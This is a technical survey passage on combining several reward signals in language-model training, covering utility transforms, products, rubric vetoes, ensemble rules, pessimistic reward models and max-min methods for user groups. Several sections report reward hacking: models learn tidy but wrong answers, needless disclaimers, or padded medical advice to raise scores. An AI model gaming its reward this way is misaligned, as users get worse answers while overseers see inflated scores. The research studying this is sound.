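| Average probability | 0.50 | **0.55** |
| Average logarithm | **−0.69** | −0.86 |

The second policy produces more good responses, but an agent that maximises the average logarithm prefers the first. The agent is therefore more cautious than a developer who simply wants as many good responses as possible.

Wang and colleagues chose the logarithm for a different goal, and the caution it produces is a side effect. They want the trained model to produce the good responses that the starting model would have produced, in the same proportions. Training with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies each response's original probability by e^u. If u is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good, e^u equals that chance, which gives the distribution they want.

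### A curve from economics

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe a plausible utility function. More bread is always better, for example, but each extra piece adds less than the one before. The first crumbs are enormously valuable to someone who has none, and the value of an extra piece approaches zero as the supply grows without limit.

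A standard function that meets these conditions is

U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

or ln C when γ = 1. A higher γ means more risk aversion. The Inada reward transformation adapts this function to a reward r with a minimum acceptable level τ:

U(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ

β(r − τ) otherwise.

Rewards above the threshold have diminishing value, and β sets how heavily the transformation penalises rewards below it. Despite its name, the transformation doesn't meet the last Inada condition, because its slope for very low rewards is β instead of growing without limit.

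Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied the transformation only to harmlessness, then added the untransformed helpfulness score. They searched over settings and chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0. With these values, a harmlessness score of 3 counts as about 1.4, and a score of −3 counts as −6. The curve for gains is identical to that of SFELLA, the soft maximin agent, but SFELLA penalises large losses far more heavily. Helpfulness can still make up for harm, but it takes twice as much helpfulness as it would without the transformation.

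They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the same kind of helpfulness and harmlessness data that Wang and colleagues used. A larger Gemma model then compared each version's responses with those of a version trained on the plain sum. The table shows the share of decided comparisons that each version won.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 52% |
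| No extra penalty for low scores (β = 1) | 88% | 7% |
| No flattening of high scores (γ = 0) | 65% | 60% |

The full version tied in more than half of the harmlessness comparisons, won about a third, and lost about a ninth.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the extra penalty, since the version without flattening beat the plain sum on both objectives. The middle row is harder to explain, because flattening alone makes harmlessness count for less, yet it produced a model that tended to avoid answering questions. The larger Gemma model rated it less helpful than the plain-sum model in about half of comparisons and more helpful in only about 4%, with the rest tied. Something other than the shape of the curve, such as instability in training, may have affected this result.

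The plain-sum model was also a weak baseline. When asked about hot dog toppings, it suggested none and added a medical disclaimer and a smiley face, because it had learned that such phrases raise its scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues weighted the two rewards equally in this baseline, so better weights might have closed some of the gap.

### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward of

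helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A serious violation of the safety policy has a safety score of 0, which makes the whole reward 0 however helpful the response is. A refusal can still earn a high reward if it explains the problem and suggests a safe alternative, because the helpfulness score counts this as indirect help.

In a controlled experiment, human reviewers rated 90% of this model's responses safe, compared with 87% for a model trained to either comply or refuse. They found this model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its failures also tended to be less severe. But because the other model learned from refusals, the experiment doesn't show whether multiplying the scores works better than adding them.

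Two other papers compare multiplying scores with averaging them. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models that read both text and images, multiplies scores for deciding whether to reason at length, for the reasoning itself and for the final answer. It reports 49.4% on the MathVision benchmark with the product and 46.1% with the average, and the product was also 2 to 3 points better on two other benchmarks. In *Self-Harmony* (2025), the two rules ended with similar accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, though learning was slightly faster at first with the product.

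Products also have a practical problem, because a single zero score makes the whole product zero, whatever the other scores are. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a model to rank items for users, takes a weighted geometric mean but first replaces very low scores with a small positive number. Even so, it warns that the rule doesn't guarantee improvement on every objective. *C-MORAL* (2026), which is about designing molecules, uses either a geometric mean or a smoothed minimum to stop a model from ruining one chemical property to maximise another.

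### Vetoes over checklists

For tasks with no single right answer, developers often score responses with a rubric, a checklist of criteria. In the standard method that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes, a judge model checks each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of the criteria met. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that responses that meet quite different criteria can then get the same reward.

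*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this can affect medical advice. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on rubrics for health questions raised its coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. The coverage score uses detailed rubrics like those in training. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

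The model had learned to write answers four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. A reminder to drink water can earn as much reward as a correct decision about whether to go to hospital, and is much easier to write.

The researchers then changed only how they combined the criteria, not the wording. They grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. In their full method, ProRubric, a model also rewrites each group as a single description, which includes a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

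| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall judgment of the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while limiting the length of answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that the sum itself was harmful. But every trained model in the table is still far less appropriate than the untrained one, partly because ProRubric adds up the groups, so a model can still earn more by writing more. All-or-nothing scoring of the groups doesn't seem essential, since partial credit and a single overall judgment did about as well.

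Other methods use a veto on the whole response. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rest of the rubric if a response is confirmed to violate a "pitfall" criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Its model beat one trained only on checkable answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks, but the two also differed in what the rewards measured and how the judge scored them, so the veto may not explain the gain.

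A strict veto can reject good responses when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge recognises each satisfied criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all of ten criteria passes only about 60% of the time. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, using rubrics where some criteria depend on others. For example, a response should get little credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. They compared a weighted sum, a strict rule that removes the dependent credit, and a softer rule called GEAR that reduces it according to the judge's estimate of how likely the first criterion is to be met.

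With GEAR, a strong dependency leaves 20% of the credit if the first criterion definitely fails, and 60% if the judge gives it an even chance of holding. A nonlinear rule like this can do much better than a weighted sum, but a strict rule that acts as a hard veto can do worse. Across three benchmarks, a model trained with GEAR averaged 72.6, compared with 66.4 for the weighted sum and 64.0 for the strict rule. A second model gave almost the same pattern.

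### When different scores look the same

Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, attribute such failures to what they call aggregation-induced reward hacking. It can happen even when every reward measures something worthwhile.

A fixed weighted sum can give the same total to different sets of scores. If accuracy, format and length each have a weight of 1, then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both total 1, so training rewards a correct but messy answer as much as a tidy wrong one. The model then improves on whichever rewards are easiest. Once most of its answers are short, tidy and wrong, a group of sampled responses rarely contains a correct one to reinforce, and accuracy stops improving.

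The proposed remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. It gives a reward more weight if its average is lower than the others', its scores vary a lot, or it has stopped improving. AMRP multiplies these three signals, so a reward gets the most weight when all three are strong.

The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

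| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

The equal-weights model has the higher average over the three columns, 75.4 compared with 66.8. It did what it was rewarded for, and the result is a failure only because users care more about accuracy than the equal weights implied. Giving accuracy a fixed weight twice that of each other objective raised accuracy only to 45.9, while AMRP with the same preference built in reached 60.2.

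The gains depended on how much the rewards conflicted. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions with citations, AMRP raised one model's overall score from 59.2 to 75.6. In open-ended conversation, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to improve together, AMRP added less than a point.

AMRP isn't purely ESR. At any one step it is a weighted sum, so it can give the same total to different sets of scores. Its weights also depend on averages over many earlier responses, so a response's reward depends partly on how the model has performed overall.

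### Balance and caution

A rule can favour balanced responses without being averse to risk. Suppose an agent chooses between two options that are always fully helpful, one with a safety score of 0.9 every time and the other with a score of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The table compares this choice with a choice between two responses whose scores are certain.

| Rule | Sure (1, 0.2) | Sure (0.6, 0.6) | Safety always 0.9 | Safety 1 or 0 |
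|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.2 | **0.36** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | **0.6** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum of logs | −1.61 | **−1.02** | **−0.11** | −∞ |

All three nonlinear rules give the balanced response a higher score, but only the sum of logs penalizes the gamble. OpenAI's product rule would give a model the same average reward for a slight violation in every response as for a severe violation in one of every ten, if its helpfulness stayed the same.

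All-or-nothing groups can even encourage risk-taking. Suppose one policy always meets two of a group's three criteria, and another meets all three half the time and none otherwise. A plain sum favors the first policy, which earns two-thirds of the credit, while the second earns half on average. All-or-nothing scoring favors the second policy, which still averages half the credit, because the first now earns none.

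Most of the experiments therefore provide evidence about balance and very little about risk. This is clearest for best-of-k sampling, which depends only on how the responses are ranked. The product of the probabilities and the sum of their logarithms give the same ranking, so they would select the same responses.

The best evidence about risk comes from experiments in which Wang and colleagues trained models on one objective at a time, so there were no objectives to balance. The raw and transformed scores rank the responses to any one prompt identically, so the difference in the results must come from the curve of the transform. Among models that had moved about equally far from the starting model, those trained with the transform got fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones, as an aversion to spread should produce. However, the only randomness came from the prompts and the model's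 own sampling, so the result may not carry over to an agent whose tools sometimes fail.

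## How should several reward models of the same objective be combined?

If two reward models for helpfulness give the same response 9 and 1, at least one of them is wrong, whereas a 9 for helpfulness and a 1 for safety can both be right. Combining the two helpfulness scores is a decision under uncertainty because the developer doesn't know which model to trust.

A rule that favours agreement expresses a preference for balance when it combines helpfulness and safety, but caution about mistakes when it combines two models of helpfulness. More human comparisons might show that this caution was unnecessary.

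### Three rules

Developers usually build a reward-model ensemble by repeating the same training with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the members' scores for a response into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- a variance penalty, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

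Suppose that eight of ten models give a response 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. The variance is 0.64, so the third rule with λ = ½ gives 0.6 − ½ × 0.64 = 0.28. Under the mean, a single model that greatly overrates a response can make it look good. Taking the minimum prevents this if at least one model scores the response correctly, but then a single model that underrates a good response is enough to give it a low score.

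Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, so that they had a known right answer. They trained five much smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of responses. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of those choices to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then optimised a language model's responses against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

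In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved on a single small model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean eventually overoptimised, meaning the large model's score fell while the ensemble's kept rising. The worst case and the variance penalty avoided this, but all three rules ended with similar results. Their responses beat those chosen by single models in 57.8% of comparisons for the mean, 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Most of the gain came from using five models, not from the choice of rule for combining them.

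The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, the win rates were 50.8% for the mean, 57.9% for the worst case and 59.0% for the variance penalty. In another run with noisy labels, the variance between members grew by about 20% under the variance penalty but far more under the mean. This suggests that the language model was finding responses that only some members scored too highly. The two cautious rules still needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent overoptimisation completely. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered response quality.

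### Mistakes that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) at Google got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models, varying only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each, for a total of 25 per task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on comparisons like those in their training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

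The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best of 64 summaries above one from the starting model. Each ensemble has five members, all of the largest size tested.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% |
| Same pretraining, minimum | 86.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% |
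| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% |

Using more varied reward models helped more than combining them with a more cautious rule, and taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results. A more cautious rule helped slightly with the smallest models, where subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

Even in the varied ensembles, the reward models shared some mistakes. After reinforcement learning against one of these ensembles, an assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the members gave high scores to lists and long summaries, so their scores did not reveal the problem. If ten models all give a bad response a score of 3, the mean and the minimum are both 3 and the variance is zero.

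*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, treats reward hacking as a misspecification problem, in which a reward model can fit the observed comparisons well but still wrongly score the responses that optimisation leads to. If the models in an ensemble share a mistake and their scores therefore agree, no method of combining those scores can reveal it.

### One formula for the three rules

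Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who wants a response to look bad and can change how much weight each reward model gets. The weights start at p, which is equal for every member of an ensemble. Moving them to Q costs the adversary β times the KL divergence between the two. The response's reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p).

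This is the same problem as finding the best policy under a KL penalty, except that the adversary favours low scores, so the solution has the same form:

Q*(i) = p(i) exp(−rᵢ/β) / C,

where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]. With these weights the total is −β log C, so the reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the adversary leaves the weights almost unchanged, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, the formula gives approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The approximation is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

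For the ensemble with eight scores of 1 and two of −1, the results are:

| β | Formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the two dissenters' share of the weight from 20% to 65%. At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives the response a score of −2.6, although no model scored it below −1. The penalty can reverse a ranking that all the models agree on. A response that all ten models score at −1.5 has no variance, so its score stays at −1.5 and it beats the first response, even though every model scores the first higher. The exact formula can't do this, because raising any model's score always raises the result.

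Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few scores are too little data to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. They also suggest setting β to the KL penalty's weight so that developers don't have to choose λ separately, though they acknowledge that β needn't equal that weight. They ran no experiments, and Coste and colleagues' settings suggest that this default can make the variance penalty far too strong. A KL weight of 0.01 implies a λ of 50, while Coste and colleagues got good results with a λ of 0.5.

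The same mathematics can also justify an optimistic rule. In training with a KL penalty, a score of r multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β). At β = 1, eight of the models would multiply it by 2.72 and two by 0.37. The pessimistic formula corresponds to the harmonic mean of these factors, 1.19, and the mean score corresponds to their geometric mean, 1.82. A developer could instead use their ordinary average, 2.25, which is equivalent to a score of 0.81, above the mean score of 0.6. Hahami and colleagues derive this rule by treating training as Bayesian inference. The argument for pessimism is that optimisation favours high-scoring responses, and so tends to find those that the models overrate.

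### Before or after averaging over responses

These rules combine the models' scores for each response, and training then averages the results over responses. A developer could instead average each model's scores over all the responses and then take the lowest average. The first order never gives a higher score:

E[minᵢ rᵢ(y)] ≤ minᵢ E[rᵢ(y)].

This is Jensen's inequality again, because the minimum is a concave function.

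The table compares the two orders for two reward models and four policies. Each pair shows the scores from model 1 and model 2.

| Policy | Average of minimums | Minimum of averages | Minimum of average logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | **1.39** |
| Always (9, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | 1 | **5** | 1.10 |
| Coin flip between (9, 9) and (1, 1) | **5** | **5** | 1.10 |

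The two orders give the third policy different scores. If one model is right about every response, the policy's average quality is 5 regardless of which model is right, so the average of minimums is too pessimistic. But if each model is right about some responses and wrong about others, the true average could be as low as 1. The average of minimums guards against this possibility, while the minimum of averages relies on the same model being right throughout.

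Neither order protects users from variation in quality. For the last policy, the models give the same scores, with half the responses excellent and half poor, so there is no disagreement to penalise. This policy scores 5 under both orders and ranks above a steady policy that always scores 4. To make the agent averse to variation in quality, the developer has to apply a concave function to each response's score before averaging. The last column does this by taking the logarithm of each score, averaging the logarithms for each model, and using the lower average. The steady policy then ranks first.

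### Risk and ambiguity

Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they aren't. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, build on an example from Daniel Ellsberg in which event A has a probability of ⅓, and B and C share the remaining ⅔ in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on A than on B, but would also rather bet on "B or C" than on "A or C". No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first requires A to be more likely than B and the second requires B to be more likely than A.

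Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility does explain them. The agent considers a set of possible probability distributions, calculates an option's expected utility under each, and judges the option by the lowest. In the worst case, B cannot happen, so A is the better bet. "B or C" always has a probability of ⅔, while "A or C" might have only ⅓.

Taking the minimum of the models' averages is an example of this theory. The developer knows how often the policy gives each response but doesn't know which of the reward models is right, and so allows for any assignment of probabilities to them.

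Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the independence axiom with a weaker one, which applies only when the agent mixes both options with something whose value is certain. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the table, always giving the (9, 1) response or always giving the (1, 9) response is worth 1, but a coin flip between them is worth 5 because it averages 5 under both reward models. This resembles the SER agent's coin flip and raises the same problem with consistency.

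Klibanoff and colleagues' smooth model allows milder caution. An option's value is

E_μ[φ(E_π[u])],

where u describes the agent's attitude to risk, φ its attitude to ambiguity, and μ its beliefs about which probabilities π are right. Their example is a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and trusts some of them more than others. A reward-model ensemble is much like this panel. The developer would apply u to each response's score, average the results for each model, apply φ to each of those averages, and then average over the models.

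If φ is linear, ambiguity makes no difference. If the agent dislikes ambiguity to the same degree at every level of utility, Klibanoff and colleagues show that φ must be a negative exponential, −exp(−αx)/α. With α = 1/β and a linear u, this φ ranks policies by Hahami and colleagues' formula, applied to each model's average instead of to each response's scores. As α grows, the rule approaches maxmin.

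Unlike the minimum, the smooth model also separates beliefs from caution. Adding a member to an ensemble can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 50 is about 2.2 below. So under the minimum, training more models makes the agent more pessimistic, even though the developer has more information.

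Klibanoff and colleagues' derivation relies on the agent's preferences among bets on which probabilities are right, but such bets may be impossible to settle in practice. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the theory a different foundation and study the case where the agent believes that data could reveal which probabilities are right. This case fits reward models whose errors come from too few human comparisons. It fits less well when the people making the comparisons share a bias, because more of their judgments wouldn't correct it.

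### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the adversary into training and used a single reward model instead of an ensemble. Their method repeats two steps:

1. A language model writes 64 responses to each prompt and picks the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. The reward model adjusts itself to lower the average score of these picks compared with a reference model's responses, while still predicting the human comparisons well.

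The adversary must use one reward model for all the prompts, so it minimises the policy's average score, as in the minimum of averages. The final reward model is then an ordinary score that any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise.

Xu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared its summaries with human ones. The table shows how often the trained model won.

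| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model failed badly, while training on the pessimistic one worked well. But the best results with each model were almost the same, so on this task pessimism could replace the penalty but did not clearly improve on it. Using both pessimism and the penalty made the policy too cautious. In a second task, writing positive film reviews, the researchers could measure the true objective directly. The pessimistic reward model without a penalty reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary one with a penalty.

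*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data can make reward hacking worse when the model later learns from new responses. The training was conservative in that it kept the model close to a reference model, so the result isn't direct evidence against cautious ensemble rules. But it is a reason not to assume that a more conservative starting point is always safer.

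### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

A penalty can use measures of uncertainty other than an ensemble's variance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each response's score before choosing the best of N. Any such rule depends on the estimate being high where the reward model is wrong.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested several uncertainty estimates on three preference datasets by measuring the reward model's accuracy on the responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. Ensembles and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to get several scores, generally did better than choosing responses at random. But the size of the benefit varied across datasets and measures.

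*RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles with Bayesian methods, which estimate how far a single model's parameters could vary and still fit the data. The base language model's size and prior training mattered most. Most earlier researchers started from general-purpose models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that many would have done better with models already tuned to score responses.

Some reward models predict a distribution of scores for each response, and this distribution can be wide even when the model is accurate. *RewardUQ* distinguishes uncertainty due to limited data, which more comparisons can reduce, from noise in the judgments. If half of users love a joke and half hate it, an accurate model should predict a wide spread. A rule that penalises all spread would steer the language model away from the joke.

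## What happens when the rule is applied to average scores instead?

Users who disagree about a joke may belong to groups with lasting differences in taste. A developer can train a reward model for each group, but has to combine the groups' scores. Combining them for each response, as ESR does, favours jokes that everyone finds fairly funny. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the developer combines the groups' average scores instead. The model can then do just as well by telling each group's favourite joke half the time.

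### Raising the worst-off group's average

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed an early method of this kind because a single reward model trained on pooled data mostly learns the majority's taste. When they trained one on equal numbers of users from two groups, it predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than guessing.

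They therefore train a reward model for each group. The algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on the users assigned to it, and repeats, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In their tests, it had sorted every user correctly after four rounds.

The language model then maximises

min_g E[r_g(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

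where r_g is the reward for group g and the average covers all prompts and responses. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to raise it.

In a small experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated users, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger experiment with Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the results. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original for one pair of user groups. Group A wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could understand, and group B wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.

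| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, ten times as many users in A | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Two other pairs of groups showed a similar pattern. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but group B's gain doesn't seem to have lowered group A's score.

A review can be both positive and short, so the GPT-2 model could please both groups with the same review. The Tulu 2 groups wanted incompatible things, but each group's win rate doesn't show whether the same answers pleased both groups or different answers pleased each. Chakraborty and colleagues also didn't train a model on the lowest reward for each response, which would have shown whether the order mattered.

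### Why a compromise gets no special credit

*MPO* (2025) points out that the max-min objective is closely related to a weighted sum. The lower of two averages is also the lowest value that any weighted average of them can take:

min(m₁, m₂) = min over w of [w m₁ + (1 − w) m₂].

With a KL penalty, the connection is even closer. The best policy under the max-min rule is also the best policy for an ordinary weighted sum with the right fixed weights:

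π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β).

This is true of any concave rule applied to averages, because an SER agent behaves like one that maximises a weighted sum when changes in policy are small. No small change improves the best policy, so it is also at the only peak of that weighted sum minus the KL penalty. The minimum rule has a corner where the averages are equal, but suitable weights still exist there.

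So an SER model rates a compromise only by its weighted sum. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give responses that score (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and β is 1. The table shows how often the best policy gives each response.

| Rule | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of each response's scores | 4.5% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Minimum of the average scores | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% |

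In the second row, the right weights are equal, so the extreme responses each score 5 and the compromise scores 4. Both groups average about 4.8, slightly better than if they always got the compromise, although most responses please only one of them.

The max-min rule is still useful, because the developer doesn't know the right weights in advance and the rule finds them. But according to *MPO*, training can be unstable when objectives compete, and training several reward models takes a lot of resources. Srewa and colleagues object that updating only for the worst-off group ignores everyone else. Their own method, which gives more weight to groups with low past rewards, raised the worst-off group's alignment by up to 28% compared with plain averaging. In most settings, it also kept overall alignment higher than a minimum rule did.

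### Projection optimisation

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use weighted sums to optimise a wider family of rules. They combine m objectives with a p-norm,

(α₁r₁^p + … + α_m r_m^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1,

where the weights α add up to 1. At p = 1 this is a weighted average. Lower values of p put more emphasis on the lowest rewards, and as p approaches minus infinity only the lowest counts.

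Their method works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a target score c. The target set contains every vector of average rewards whose p-norm is at least c.
2. The algorithm finds the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards, then estimates that policy's average reward on each objective, minus the KL penalty.
3. It averages these vectors over all the policies found so far and locates the nearest point in the target set.
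4. The direction from the average to that point gives the weights for the next weighted sum, so the objectives furthest below target get the most weight.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies.

Suppose the target is an average of at least 5 on both objectives, the responses are again (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and there is no KL penalty. With equal weights, (9, 1) and (1, 9) tie for the highest score, so the first policy might always give (9, 1). The nearest point in the target set is (9, 5), which differs only on the second objective. That objective therefore gets all the weight, and the second policy always gives (1, 9). An even mixture of the two policies averages (5, 5), which meets the target, so the algorithm returns that mixture. This is the same coin flip as in the three-action task.

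Xiong and Singh train one policy for each objective. They then approximate the best policy for any weighted sum of the objectives by raising each trained policy's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. They can then change the weights without more training. They ran seven rounds.

The paper introduces the p-norm to combine each response's rewards, but the target set applies it to the average rewards. These are different goals, even with only two possible responses. Suppose response A scores (4, 0) and response B scores (0, 1), with p = ½, equal weights and no KL penalty.

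| Policy | Average rewards | Average of the p-norms | p-norm of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (4, 0) | **1** | 1 |
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | (3.2, 0.2) | 0.85 | **1.25** |
| Always B | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An ESR agent would always give A, but an SER agent would give B a fifth of the time because even a small average on the second objective raises its score a lot compared with an average of zero. The choice of metric therefore changes which policy is best, though Xiong and Singh describe their formulation as an "alternative metric".

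It also affects how to read their results. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and measured the distance from its average rewards to the target set. For harmlessness and helpfulness, with equal weights and p = ½, the distances were:

| Method | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Projection | 0.015 |
| Two methods based on a fixed weighted sum | 0.078 and 0.103 |
| Training on each response's p-norm | 1.314 |

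The ESR model in the last row wasn't trained to balance averages, which are what the test measures, so its poor result doesn't necessarily count against ESR. Its training also replaced negative rewards with zero, which Xiong and Singh suspect left it with too little signal to learn from. For harmlessness and humour, projection had almost no advantage over the better of the two weighted-sum methods at equal weights (0.720 compared with 0.723).

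Projection and MaxMin-RLHF each did better on one pair of rewards. On harmlessness and humour, the lower of the two average rewards was 1.10 with projection and 1.15 with MaxMin-RLHF. On harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 0.03 with projection and −0.14 with MaxMin-RLHF. The paper describes projection as "stable and better", which the first result doesn't support.

The developer also has to choose c well. If the target is too easy, every policy that reaches it counts as equally good. If it is out of reach, the policy closest to it may not have the highest score. For example, with a target of 10 on both objectives, averages of (6, 4.9) are closer than (5, 5) but score lower under the minimum rule, 4.9 rather than 5. Xiong and Singh prove that the loss in score under this rule is small if c is close to the best achievable value.

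### A product inside the average

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, also use a nonlinear rule to balance groups of users, but they apply it to each response. For a policy that gives one fixed response to each prompt, their main objective is

E_x[(r₁ − r₁⁰)(r₂ − r₂⁰) … (r_M − r_M⁰)],

where r_m is group m's reward for the response and r_m⁰ is its reward for the response it likes least. The product is inside the average over prompts, so this is ESR. They also study the sum and the minimum in the same position.

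In one of their examples, half of users like option A best and B least, the other half have the reverse preference, and everyone's second choice is C. Each user gets 1 from their favourite, 0 from their least favourite and v from C. Pooling the users' comparisons hides v because every pairwise vote is a tie.

The product rule picks C whenever v is above zero, because A and B each give half the users zero reward. An agent that maximises the lower average reward picks C only if v is above ½. Otherwise it alternates between A and B, which gives each group an average of ½. At v = 0.4, the product rule therefore gives everyone a mediocre answer, while maximising the lower average gives half the users a perfect answer and the other half a useless one.

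Zhong and colleagues prove that the loss from imperfect reward models can grow in proportion to the number of groups. The product also needs more varied data than a sum. It measures each reward from the group's least favourite response, so the reward models have to be accurate about bad responses too. Xiong and Singh object that the developer has to retrain the language model whenever the rule changes. With SER, the developer can reuse the policies trained for each objective.

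### When can a model take turns?

Taking turns is reasonable if each user gets many responses and cares about the overall mix. Someone who asks for a joke every day may prefer a favourite on half the days to a mildly amusing one every day. Taking turns is much less reasonable for someone who asks a single question about a tenancy dispute, if the model could have given everyone an acceptable answer.

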